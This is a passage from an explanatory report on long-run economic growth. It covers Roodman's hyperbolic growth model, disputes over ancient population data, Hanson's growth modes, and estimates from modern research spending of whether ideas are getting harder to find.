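| Preferred: from 10,000 BC, one observation per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Annual observations after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1,000,000 BC | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1,000,000 BC, annual observations after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Early output lower, by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early output higher, by up to 2.7 times | 0.62 | 2043 |
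| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

B stays between 0.4 and 0.65 throughout. Roodman prefers one observation per decade because annual data contain booms and slumps that soon reverse, which could make long-run acceleration look weaker. He prefers to start in 10,000 BC partly because human society may have worked differently before language. With data starting in 1,000,000 BC and annual observations after 1950, the model implies about a 2% chance that our ancestors would ever achieve sustained growth. With one observation per decade after 1950, the chance is about 39%.

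If the data end in 2000, the median date is 2031, 16 years earlier than with data to 2019. The 19 additional years of data moved the median later by almost as many years, as the simple formula predicts when growth does not accelerate. With De Long's series, the median date has already passed.

Roodman also fitted the model to other series. For population, the median explosion date is 2175 and B is 0.56, about half of Kremer's estimate of 1.03. Part of this difference probably comes from Roodman's newer data, which include five decades of slowing population growth. The model does much worse on world income per person, where the fitted parameters imply that the typical history would have exploded before 6000 BC.

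### How recent growth compares with the model

Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before each observation and then finding where that observation fell in the predicted distribution. If the model were right, about a tenth of the observations would fall in each tenth of the distribution, and one observation's position would not help predict the next one's.

Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted distribution, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. Growth during the Industrial Revolution was therefore faster than the model predicted from earlier history, even though the model predicts acceleration. The four observations since 1990 all fell at low percentiles. In the fit to all the data, the percentiles decline steadily from 1960 onwards, and a formal test rejects the assumption that they are independent.

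World output was growing by about 3% a year in 2019. With B = 0.55, the simple formula gives 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, until output becomes infinite, which would be around 2080 instead of 2047. For the date to be 2047, output would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, more than double the actual rate.

Roodman does not report the growth rate his model implies for 2019, but we can calculate it from his estimates. Putting s = 0.000147, B = 0.552 and output of 73,640 billion dollars into s · Y^B gives 7.1% a year. The next table repeats this calculation for earlier dates and compares the results with growth in his data.

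| Year | Growth implied by the fitted model | Actual average growth to the next date |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1960 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 2000 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 2010 | 6.0% | 3.6% |
| 2019 | 7.1% | 2.9% (2018 to 2019) |

In the 1950s and 1960s, output grew much faster than the model implied, and from the 1980s it grew more slowly. The unusually fast growth had raised the level of output, so the model then predicted even faster growth, which did not occur. The same happened with von Foerster's equation for population.

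By the simple formula, growth of 7.1% leaves about 25 years. The stochastic model leaves slightly longer because fluctuations reduce compound growth. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves output 1% below its starting level. Allowing for this reduces typical growth to about 6.6% and gives 27 years, close to Roodman's result. The 2047 date therefore depends on the model's predicted growth rate for an economy of this size, which was more than twice the actual rate. The 2080 date is no more reliable, because it requires growth to start accelerating again immediately.

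The model can accommodate such a large shortfall because it allows very large shocks. At 2019's level of output, the estimates imply random variation in annual growth with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. In Roodman's data, annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. He warns that the convenient form of the random term, which ties the size of the shocks to B, may misstate how random economic history has been.

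### From the curve to the returns to research

A curve for total output cannot identify the parameters of the idea production function without further assumptions. Roodman makes these assumptions in a model where technology, capital, labour and education produce output, and people reinvest part of that output in all four.

His simplest example starts with one unit of each input and one unit of output a year. Over a generation, reinvestment adds one unit to every input, doubling each. Doubling labour, capital and education together doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. In the next generation, reinvestment adds four units to each input, raising it from two to six. Because each input triples, output grows ninefold (3 × 3), from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation.

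As growth accelerates in this kind of model, all the inputs start to grow together, and output behaves approximately like the single-variable curve. Suppose that research effort is a fixed share of output, that λ = 1, and that doubling all inputs except technology doubles output. Roodman's approximation then gives

β ≈ 1 − 2B + 1/(2B)

For B = 0.55, β is about 0.8, with a standard error of 0.18. At β = 1, a given amount of research spending adds the same absolute amount to technology no matter how advanced technology already is. Roodman concludes that returns have been roughly constant in this sense over the long run. His four main samples give values of β from about 0.5 to 1.3.

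When he applies the same measure of research effort to the modern US data of Bloom and colleagues, he gets a β of 4.0. The two figures are far apart, but even the higher one does not prevent an explosion in this model. With β = 4, the approximation gives a B of about 0.15, which would put the explosion roughly 220 years away, starting from 3% growth. Growth can still accelerate as ideas get much harder to find, if the resources devoted to finding them increase fast enough.

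This result depends on output feeding back into every input, including the number of people. In the simple example, richer economies raise more workers and build more machines. The link from income to population broke down after the 1960s, so we cannot infer from the historical value of B whether the remaining feedback is strong enough to produce acceleration.

### Roodman's interpretation

Roodman takes the fit as a sign that the world economy is unstable and that its growth rate could change greatly in either direction. He does not expect output to become infinite. He follows Johansen and Sornette, who wrote that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, the infinity marks the point where something the equation leaves out becomes important.

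The equation omits the years that real inventions take to develop and adopt, treating innovation as continuous and its spread as instantaneous. Delays would prevent output from becoming infinite, but it could still become enormous. Roodman considers AI the most plausible way for this to happen. The model also fixes the shares of output that people reinvest, although these would probably change as growth accelerated.

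The model also omits natural resources. Roodman ran a simulation in which resources slowly replenish themselves but economic activity uses them up. Output accelerates as before until the resources run out, then collapses to almost nothing. He hopes this is unrealistic, and he chose the rate of depletion only for illustration. But the simulation shows that an economy can follow a hyperbolic path for thousands of years and then leave it.

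He also questions the usual assumption that steady growth is normal. US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, and many economists expect similar growth to continue. Standard models, however, produce constant growth only if the modeller assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Population is the most natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person.

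This is a reasonable argument against assuming that the steady growth of the last two centuries must continue. It is a weaker argument for expecting a new acceleration, because growth can also stay steady for a long time while temporary sources, such as a rising share of people in research, make up for slower population growth. Roodman leaves open whether the recent steadiness is a pause in the acceleration or the start of a lasting slowdown.

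## Weak data and rival curves in the long-run record

Kremer and Roodman fitted their curves to figures for ancient times that are mostly later guesses. Many authors took their figures from earlier guesses. Critics doubt that such data can show whether growth sped up gradually as population rose, or jumped once with farming and again with industry.

### Where the population figures come from

*How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* (Newberry, 2023) compares six population datasets and describes the method behind all of them as educated guesswork. At best, an author collects estimates for each region, adjusts them based on the region's history and adds them up. Authors usually start from older estimates, so few of the datasets are independent.

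The most influential source is the 1978 atlas by McEvedy and Jones. Kremer took most of his figures from it, and the economic historian Angus Maddison drew on it heavily for dates before 1500. The figures in HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, are nearly identical to the atlas's until the mid-twentieth century. McEvedy and Jones relied on estimates from the 1940s. For the period before 10,000 BC, they reasoned partly from how densely gorillas live today, and they joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky".

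In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Kremer's figures for 4000, 3000, 2000 and 1000 BC are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million. The population nearly doubles every thousand years, which looks more like an assumption about growth than four separate estimates.

Other series have similar problems. Jean-Noël Biraben wrote in 1980 that he had no time or means to look for new evidence, so he drew a curve through the published figures for each country and extended it into the past. The demographer John Durand graded an older series by Colin Clark and gave most entries a D, which meant that Clark had assumed a growth rate instead of using evidence from that place and time. Anyone who fits a growth curve to such numbers partly recovers the assumed rate.

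For the period before farming, Deevey multiplied a guess at population density by the area people inhabited. His figure of one million people in 300,000 BC comes from 0.012 people per square kilometre on 85 million square kilometres. Kenneth Weiss used the same method in 1984 and published a figure of half a million people for a time between 1 million and 500,000 BC. Roodman noticed that Weiss's density and area multiply to 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

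Roodman also observes that published world totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but authors who copy one another will tend to agree. The ranges are much wider at some important dates. A comparison by the U.S. Census Bureau gives 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC, 5 to 20 million for 5000 BC and 170 to 400 million for AD 1. HYDE's own margins of error are 100% in 10,000 BC, 75% in AD 1 and 25% in 1700.

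The population estimate for AD 1 determines whether growth appears to speed up or slow down afterwards. The table keeps Kremer's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BC and 425 million for 1500, and changes only the AD 1 estimate.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (McEvedy and Jones) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (Biraben) | 0.042% | 0.034% |
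| 300 million (United Nations, 1999) | 0.043% | 0.023% |
| 400 million (highest estimate) | 0.046% | 0.004% |

Growth accelerates only if fewer than about 231 million people were alive in AD 1. Kremer used the lowest published figure.

### How De Long filled in world output

Estimating ancient output requires guessing income per person as well as population. Maddison's estimates of world income start in AD 1. *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (De Long, 1998) extended the record back a million years by estimating income from population growth.

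De Long noticed that between 1820 and about the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, in 1990 dollars. He assumed that this Malthusian relation also held in earlier times and used it to estimate income from population growth. Under this rule, income per person is about $117 higher when population grows by 0.1% a year than when it does not grow.

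A fit to De Long's output series therefore partly recovers his assumption. His rule assigns higher incomes to faster-growing populations, so if larger populations grow faster, output accelerates more than population by construction. This effect is fairly small before industrialisation. Without his separate adjustment for new goods, income rises by about half between 10,000 BC and 1500, while population rises 106-fold. The guesses about population therefore matter more than those about income.

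The adjustment for new goods has a larger effect. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of modern spending is on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so in his preferred series he multiplied the factor by which income had grown since then by four. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth from 1800 onwards and leaves earlier growth unchanged. It raises output growth between 1800 and 1850 from 0.75% to 1.44% a year, which makes the Industrial Revolution look more abrupt. Roodman objects that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800.

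He also doubts the income rule, because De Long derived it from a period when incomes were escaping the Malthusian limit and applied it to one when they were not. Maddison's later estimates allow a check. According to the OECD's summary of his work, world population rose by a sixth between AD 1 and 1000 while income per person fell slightly, so output grew by roughly 13%. In De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, output grows by 91% over the same millennium, partly because Kremer's population figures rise faster.

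Roodman also has to fill gaps in his own series. He starts from subsistence income in 10,000 BC and uses Maddison's figures for AD 1, 1000 and from 1500 on. Between these dates, he assumes that income rises and falls with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death reduced the population, although historians think that European survivors became richer. His estimates of B for output and for population are almost identical, but they are not independent evidence, because most of the pre-industrial growth in his output series is population growth.

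### Garfinkel's test

Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate of the world economy rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. In this report's notation, the claim is that B = 1.

He focused on data before the Industrial Revolution. Economists agree that growth rose during industrialisation, so a regression that includes that period will show faster growth at larger populations whatever the cause. Kremer's theory, unlike most others, also implies that growth had been rising for thousands of years beforehand.

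Garfinkel used population figures up to 1700 to estimate that B lies between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so he could not reject constant exponential growth. In Kremer's series, population rose 122-fold between 5000 BC and 1700, so the growth rate should have risen 122-fold if B = 1, 11-fold if B = 0.5, and not at all if B = 0. Garfinkel put little weight on his estimate because the population figures are so unreliable, and he concluded that we are largely ignorant about growth before modern times.

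With λ = 1 and land's share of output at one third, Kremer's model implies a β of 0 if B = 1, but a β between 1.5 and 3.6 if B is in Garfinkel's range. Small errors in ancient population figures can therefore turn an optimistic estimate of research returns into a pessimistic one.

Garfinkel also suspects that the model overstates how much growth came from innovation. Based on his reading about China between AD 200 and 1800, he attributes much of the country's growth to crops brought from elsewhere, such as early-ripening rice and American plants, and to turning marshes and hillsides into farmland. Farming more land raises output without new ideas, although adapting a foreign crop may require some.

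He prefers to think of the Industrial Revolution as a change from one kind of economy to another. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Fossil fuels removed the limit this placed on the energy supply. The change began in Britain, although China had about 30 times as many people. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that trade raised English wages, which made it worthwhile to invent labour-saving machines that ran on England's cheap coal.

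### What the replies establish

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that rejecting B = 1 does not settle the main question, because growth is hyperbolic at any B above 0, including his own estimate of 0.55 for output. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important claim. He added that he would consider accurate data consistent with hyperbolic growth if they gave an estimate of B for 5000 BC to 1700 that was not significantly below 0.5.

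Garfinkel's estimate is therefore evidence against Kremer's exponent of about 1, but not against every hyperbolic curve, because growth is clearly hyperbolic at the top of his range (B = 0.5). Roodman's point is also limited. A positive B estimated from the full record might come entirely from the jump at industrialisation, so it does not show that growth was already accelerating before then.

Roodman's other criticism was that Garfinkel never specified how random shocks affect growth. Without a model of those shocks, a researcher can dismiss any mismatch between a curve and the data as noise, and it is hard to say that one curve fits better than another. Garfinkel accepted this too, but said he would not trust a result from such poor data if it depended on the choice of statistical model.

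The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration on other grounds. He accepted that a 50% error in the AD 1 population estimate could remove the apparent acceleration before 1500. But growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better, and he considers a single accelerating process simpler than separate eras with their own growth rates. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. He also pointed out that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-off event, increased the Old World's population in this period.

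They disagree partly because they address different questions. Only data from before industrialisation can distinguish Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution from its rivals, but a forecaster who wants to know how often growth has accelerated has no reason to discard the last three centuries.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson mathematically modeled world output over two million years as a series of separate eras, or growth modes, each with a constant growth rate. He used De Long's preferred series, including its adjustment for new goods, but replaced the figures before 10,000 BC.

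In a draft from May 2000, Hanson fitted two versions of his growth model. One adds four exponential curves together, as if each part of the economy grew independently. The other combines three curves with a formula that lets a new growth mode replace the old one abruptly or blend with it slowly. He dates each mode from when it became the largest contributor to output.

| Mode | Four curves: doubling time | Four curves: date | Three curves: doubling time | Three curves: date |
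|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the version with three curves because he has no natural interpretation for the 58-year mode. A simple sum of three curves fits much worse, because industry took over too gradually for a simple sum to match. His formula makes the change to farming sharp, which he attributes to hunters and farmers competing for the same land. Industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

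In this account, a faster-growing activity starts small inside the old economy and eventually dominates it. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson suggests that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or technology reaches a certain level. Roodman objects that the fitted equation contains no such mechanism. Taken literally, it implies that industry was already growing two million years ago but was too small to notice.

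Hanson's average error is 1.8% with four curves and 1.7% with three, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola. But each of his versions has eight adjustable numbers for 54 data points, while a hyperbola has three, so a closer fit is unsurprising. The data also favour constant growth within some eras. The farming mode's doubling time of about 900 years is close to the regular doublings in the ancient population figures. For the hunting era, Hanson used the half-million estimate that Weiss seems to have miscalculated. If the correct figure were 9.65 million, the population would have shrunk before farming began.

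We can also check the preferred version against recent growth. When two modes contribute equally, the formula makes the economy's growth rate the average of theirs. In 2020, that average is about 5.5% a year. Measured output grew by 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019, or about 4.3% with De Long's adjustment. The model overpredicts growth, but by less than Roodman's hyperbola does.

Hanson predicts the next growth mode by assuming it will resemble earlier ones. In the three-curve version, growth sped up by a factor of about 150 to 250 at each change of mode, including an earlier change from the slow growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. Another change of this size would give a doubling time of one to three weeks. In the final version of the paper, Hanson predicts a doubling time in days and calls the evidence weak. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects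 the change within a century or so and thinks it would take less than five years, after which the economy would double at least every month.

The timing of the next mode is less certain than the speed. If industry multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The version with four curves gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. It gives 2162 if industry lasts as many doublings as the growth of animal brains did. Each set of dates is based on only two to four past modes.

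Roodman points out that a sequence of modes can also end in a singularity. If every mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and each is about 100 times faster than the last, the modes shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

### Why both curves fit

A log-log plot of the growth rate against output shows why the two models are hard to tell apart. Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line with slope B. Hanson's modes appear as a staircase, where the growth rate stays constant while output rises a few hundredfold, then jumps by a similar factor. In his preferred fit, a line through the steps has a slope of about 0.9, close to Kremer's estimate. Each step has only a few reliable data points, so either shape can appear to fit.

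Individual inventions can make the difference even harder to see. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that each technology raises output quickly at first, then more slowly as it spreads to users who benefit less. Many such boosts close together look like smooth growth, while longer gaps between them look like stagnation.

Growth within the farming era would distinguish the models best. Suppose we fix the population in 5000 BC and put it at 610 million in 1700. Constant growth and hyperbolic growth then imply very different populations in AD 1:

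| Population in 5000 BC | AD 1, constant growth | AD 1, B = 0.5 | AD 1, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 180 million | 48 million | 19 million |
| 20 million | 256 million | 132 million | 72 million |
| 40 million | 306 million | 202 million | 132 million |

Published estimates of the population in AD 1 range from 170 to 400 million. Constant growth gives a figure within that range in every row, but B = 0.5 does so only in the bottom row, where the population in 5000 BC matches an unusually high estimate that De Long attributes to Blaxter. B = 1 never gives a figure within the range, which supports Garfinkel's case against it. The comparison is weaker evidence against B = 0.5, because AD 1 may have been an unusually good time. Biraben's figures fall from 255 million in AD 1 to 206 million in AD 400. Researchers may also have assumed steady growth when they filled in population figures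 for the early dates.

Separate regional histories would help too. If farming caused a jump, growth should have risen when each region adopted it, even where few people lived. If population was the main cause, growth should have risen gradually and sooner in the more populous regions. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate continents but found the data inadequate. For the Americas before 1500, the atlas has estimates for only six dates.

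### Archaeological and genetic evidence

Newer methods avoid copying old population tables. Larger populations leave more bones, tools and pots, so archaeologists can estimate how a region's population changed from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds in each period. Garfinkel examined several such series, and many show a burst of growth in a particular millennium. Archaeologists usually attribute these bursts to the start of intensive farming in the region. Roodman called this analysis his favourite part of Garfinkel's work and considers it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

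Christiano was less convinced. The bursts come at different dates in different places, and he found that random but continuously accelerating processes often produce similar patterns. Researchers might also identify the start of "intensive" farming by looking for the burst itself, which Garfinkel could not rule out. He put the chance at about one in three that these data are useless for choosing between the two explanations.

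Old remains also decay. If a constant share of them disappears each century, the measured growth rate is too high by the same amount in every period, which makes accelerating growth look steadier than it was. People who start farming also leave different remains, so the number of finds can change even if the population does not. Newberry concludes that archaeology can support estimates for some regions and periods but not for the world over many millennia.

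Geneticists estimate past population sizes from the ages of mutations in people alive today. Using this method, Gignoux, Henn and Mountain (2011) found that populations grew five times as fast after the invention of farming as during earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. This supports the view that growth accelerated then, but by far less than the roughly 250-fold jump in Hanson's preferred fit. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because hunter-gatherers grew much faster during expansions than on average over two million years.

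Genetic methods estimate the *effective* population, which depends on how many people left descendants and how varied those descendants are. If one group with better farming methods wiped out another and took over its land, the total population could grow while genetic diversity, and so the effective population, fell. Garfinkel had hoped that the effective and total populations would at least grow at similar rates, but after a commenter raised this objection, he agreed that the genetic data probably provide little evidence of how fast the total population grew.

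## Returns measured from modern research effort

For modern economies, economists can compare research effort directly with the growth that followed, instead of relying on guesses about ancient populations. The US national accounts record research spending back to 1929.

### More scientists, same growth

The number of US scientists and engineers doing research has grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. Jones (2002) estimates that they made up about 0.25% of American workers in 1950 and more than 0.75% in 1993. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, as in Romer's model, a fivefold increase would have raised growth from about 2% a year to about 10%.

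Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, found that US growth had changed little. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of US income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The extended line overestimated actual income by only about 5%. Growth averaged 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% after it. These averages are imprecise because growth varies widely from year to year. When Jones compared 1880–1929 with 1950–1987, his 95% confidence interval for the change in growth ran from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. Even a rise of 1.9 points is far short of the 8 points that a fivefold increase in researchers should have produced.

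Jones used this steadiness as a test. A model in which a permanent change in some variable permanently changes growth can fit steady growth only if that variable has hardly moved or something else has offset its effect almost exactly. Two classes of model failed. The first was *AK models*, in which growth comes from accumulating machines and skills without diminishing returns, so a higher investment rate raises growth permanently. Investment rates rose in many rich countries after 1950, but Jones estimated that a permanent rise in investment affects growth for only eight to ten years. The second was the research-based models of Romer, of Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Jones considered the evidence against these especially strong.

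The test rejects β = 0 for the economy as a whole, but it does not reject the product-line models of Young, Peretto and others, which economists can test only with data on single products.

### From research productivity to β

Bloom and colleagues turned Jones's comparison into a measurement. They write growth as a product of two numbers:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers

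Research productivity is therefore the percentage growth that each researcher produces. In Romer's model it is constant, and this is the hypothesis they test.

For the whole US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology growth by the average growth of total factor productivity in each decade. It measures research effort by taking national investment in "intellectual property products" and dividing it by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. If graduates earn $50,000 a year, for example, $10 million of spending counts as 200 effective researchers. The calculation treats money spent on laboratories and materials as if it had been spent on hiring researchers.

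To get β from these data, set λ to 1 in the idea production function and divide both sides by research effort:

g_A / L = θ · A^(−β)

The left-hand side is research productivity. It falls by β% whenever technology improves by 1%, so

β = (yearly fall in research productivity) / (yearly growth of technology)

Between the 1930s and the years 2000–2014, effective researchers increased 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of this fall simply mirrors the rise in research effort, and the slowdown in TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of 2. TFP grew by about 1.65% a year on average, which gives

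β = 5.1 / 1.65 ≈ 3.1

and so r = 1/3.1, or about 0.32. At a decline of 5.1% a year, research productivity halves roughly every 14 years, so the United States has to double its research effort that often just to keep growth constant.

Setting λ to 1 affects β much more than r. If λ were 0.5, part of the fall in research productivity would come from researchers getting in each other's way. The same data would then give a β of about 1.8 and an r of 0.28.

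The choice of wage also affects the estimate. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, so average pay may rise more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant ability. Dividing research spending by average pay would then exaggerate the growth of research effort. *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) repeats the calculations with a wage that grows one percentage point a year faster, which reduces β for the whole economy to 2.5. Dividing by GDP per person instead gives 2.6. These values of β imply an r of 0.38 to 0.40.

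The fall was also uneven. Research productivity rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered. From the 1980s to the 2000s, research productivity fell by a factor of 1.7, or about 2.4% a year, which is less than half the average rate for the full period.

### Chips, crops, medicines and firms

Bloom and colleagues also studied individual products to test the product-line models. If research productivity were constant within each line, the same number of corn breeders should raise corn yields by the same percentage every year. The case studies show that maintaining a steady growth rate usually takes more and more researchers.

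The table gives the results. The appendix reports most cases with the faster-growing wage. Removing the extra percentage point of wage growth recovers the baseline figures, with β matching to within about 0.1. The last column shows β when GDP per person replaces the wage. Where a cell has two values for a crop, one is based only on research on better seeds, and the other also includes research on protecting the crop from pests and disease.

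| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Half-life (years) | β | β using GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, TFP | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 14 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Semiconductor industry, TFP | 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 12 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| US farming, US research | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 19 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| US farming, global research | 1980–2010 | 5.5% | 13 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
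| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 9.9%; 6.2% | 7; 11 | 7.1; 4.5 | 6.3; 3.7 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3%; 4.4% | 9; 16 | 6.4; 3.8 | 5.3; 2.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 3.4%; rose 1.3% | 20; none | 2.6; −1.0 | 1.6; −1.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6.1%; 3.3% | 11; 21 | 6.8; 3.7 | 5.6; 2.4 |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 | – | – |
| Firms, by sales | 3 decades | 11.1% | 6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
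| Firms, by market value | 3 decades | 9.2% | 8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Firms, by employment | 3 decades | 14.5% | 5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Firms, by sales per employee | 3 decades | 4.4% | 16 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Chips have one of the fastest falls in research productivity but the smallest positive β. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2, which means each doubling in transistors reduced research productivity by only about 13%. Over more than 20 doublings, these reductions compounded to the 18-fold fall.

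Across the whole economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41 while TFP rose only 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings. Each doubling of TFP therefore cut research productivity by almost 90%. A permanent 1% increase in research effort would eventually raise the number of transistors per chip by about 5%, but TFP by only 0.3%. These percentages are hard to compare because doubling the transistors on a chip does not double a computer's value to its user.

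The chip estimate also depends on finding all the early research. Bloom and colleagues added up spending by more than 35 companies. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they estimated semiconductor research spending from the share of each company's patents that concerned semiconductors. Leaving out a company that was active in the 1970s would make research effort seem to grow faster than it did, so they paid particular attention to those years.

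The crop estimates are less reliable than the chip estimate. The yields come from actual farms, so they also reflect weather, pests and farming methods. The research figures require several assumptions. The researchers knew how private seed research was divided between crops for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and interpolated the rest. They had no direct figures by crop for private crop protection, so they averaged three related measures. Adding crop protection lowers β for every crop, and for cotton it reverses the result.

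For medicine, they counted the new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved. Research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014, while approvals showed little trend. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, but a recovery in approvals reduced the overall fall to a factor of 5. Ufuk Akcigit and Qingmin Liu suggested that part of the decline may come from companies repeating one another's failures. Such duplication would belong in λ and would not show that good drugs had become harder to find.

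A count of drugs doesn't measure how much each one helps, so they also studied deaths from cancer and heart disease. They measured output as years of life saved and effort as the number of scientific publications or clinical trials. Research productivity fell by factors between 1.2 and 25.3, depending on the disease and the measure of effort. None of the medical cases yields a β, because the output is a count of drugs or years instead of a percentage growth rate.

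The firms come from Compustat, a database of listed companies. Research productivity declined in more than 85% of them. The typical β is only about 1 because the firms' sales grew quickly, by about 10% a year. Sales can also grow when a firm takes customers from rivals, which adds nothing to technology in the economy as a whole.

Falling research productivity within existing products does not prove that it falls for the whole economy. New fields might always replace exhausted ones, as electric motors and then computer chips followed steam engines. Nicholas Bloom told the economist Tyler Cowen that individual areas obviously slow down, and that the question is whether enough new ones appear. Answering it requires economy-wide figures, which include gains from new fields as far as TFP records them. The case studies help reject the product-line models, but an AI growth model that covers the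 whole economy needs the aggregate β.

One explanation for falling research productivity is that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. The economist Benjamin Jones found that inventors get their first patent at an older age than they used to, and that research teams have grown.

### What counts as an idea

The claim that ideas are getting harder to find requires a way to count them. Bloom and his co-authors define an idea as something that raises technology by a fixed percentage, and they concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why a fixed percentage should be the benchmark.

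Guzey, Rischel and colleagues show in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that measured research productivity in chips depends heavily on how an idea is defined. Between 1971 and 2014, productivity fell 18-fold if each idea adds a fixed percentage of transistors, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number. It rose under the second definition because the number of transistors added to a chip each year grew more than a million-fold over the period.

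Guzey and colleagues also object that the definition of research productivity changes between cases. Life expectancy and crop yields have both risen in a roughly straight line, but Bloom and his co-authors measure gains in life expectancy in years and gains in crop yields in percentages. Assuming that each extra year of life takes more ideas than the one before, Guzey and colleagues find that medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006.

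This is a good objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere, and it makes the medical results hard to interpret. It affects estimates of β much less, because the idea production function relates research effort to the level of technology and does not require counting ideas. With β = 0.2, each researcher adds a smaller percentage of transistors than before but a far larger number of them, so the 18-fold fall and the 64,000-fold rise are consistent with the same equation.

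Research productivity for the economy as a whole declines under both definitions. TFP rose 3.3-fold, so the absolute gain in TFP from each researcher fell by a factor of about 12 instead of 41. The definition also matters little for corn, because yields less than doubled over the period.

### Lags and knowledge that wears out

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticise the method, drawing on their experience with farm research, which has unusually long and detailed records. Bloom and his co-authors generally compare growth with research done at the same time, although they allow a five-year lag for semiconductor TFP. But in farming, a new variety can take decades to develop and spread. In the two leading models of US farm research, the effects of research last 35 and 50 years, rising at first and later falling to zero.

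The effects fall to zero because knowledge loses its usefulness. Pests evolve to attack resistant crops, the climate changes, and better varieties replace old ones. Farmers therefore need continuing research just to keep yields from falling. In these models, constant research spending eventually produces no growth, even though each dollar of research adds as much knowledge as it ever did. On this view, growth per researcher can fall without researchers becoming worse at finding ideas.

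Alston and Pardey do not dispute the basic numbers. Their own series for US research effort, which uses a price index for research instead of a wage, rose about 17-fold between 1935 and 2015. With that series, growth per unit of research fell by a factor of 38 between 1935 and 2005, close to the original 41. They also object that the investment figures measure a stock of capital instead of yearly effort, but gross investment is the amount spent in a year.

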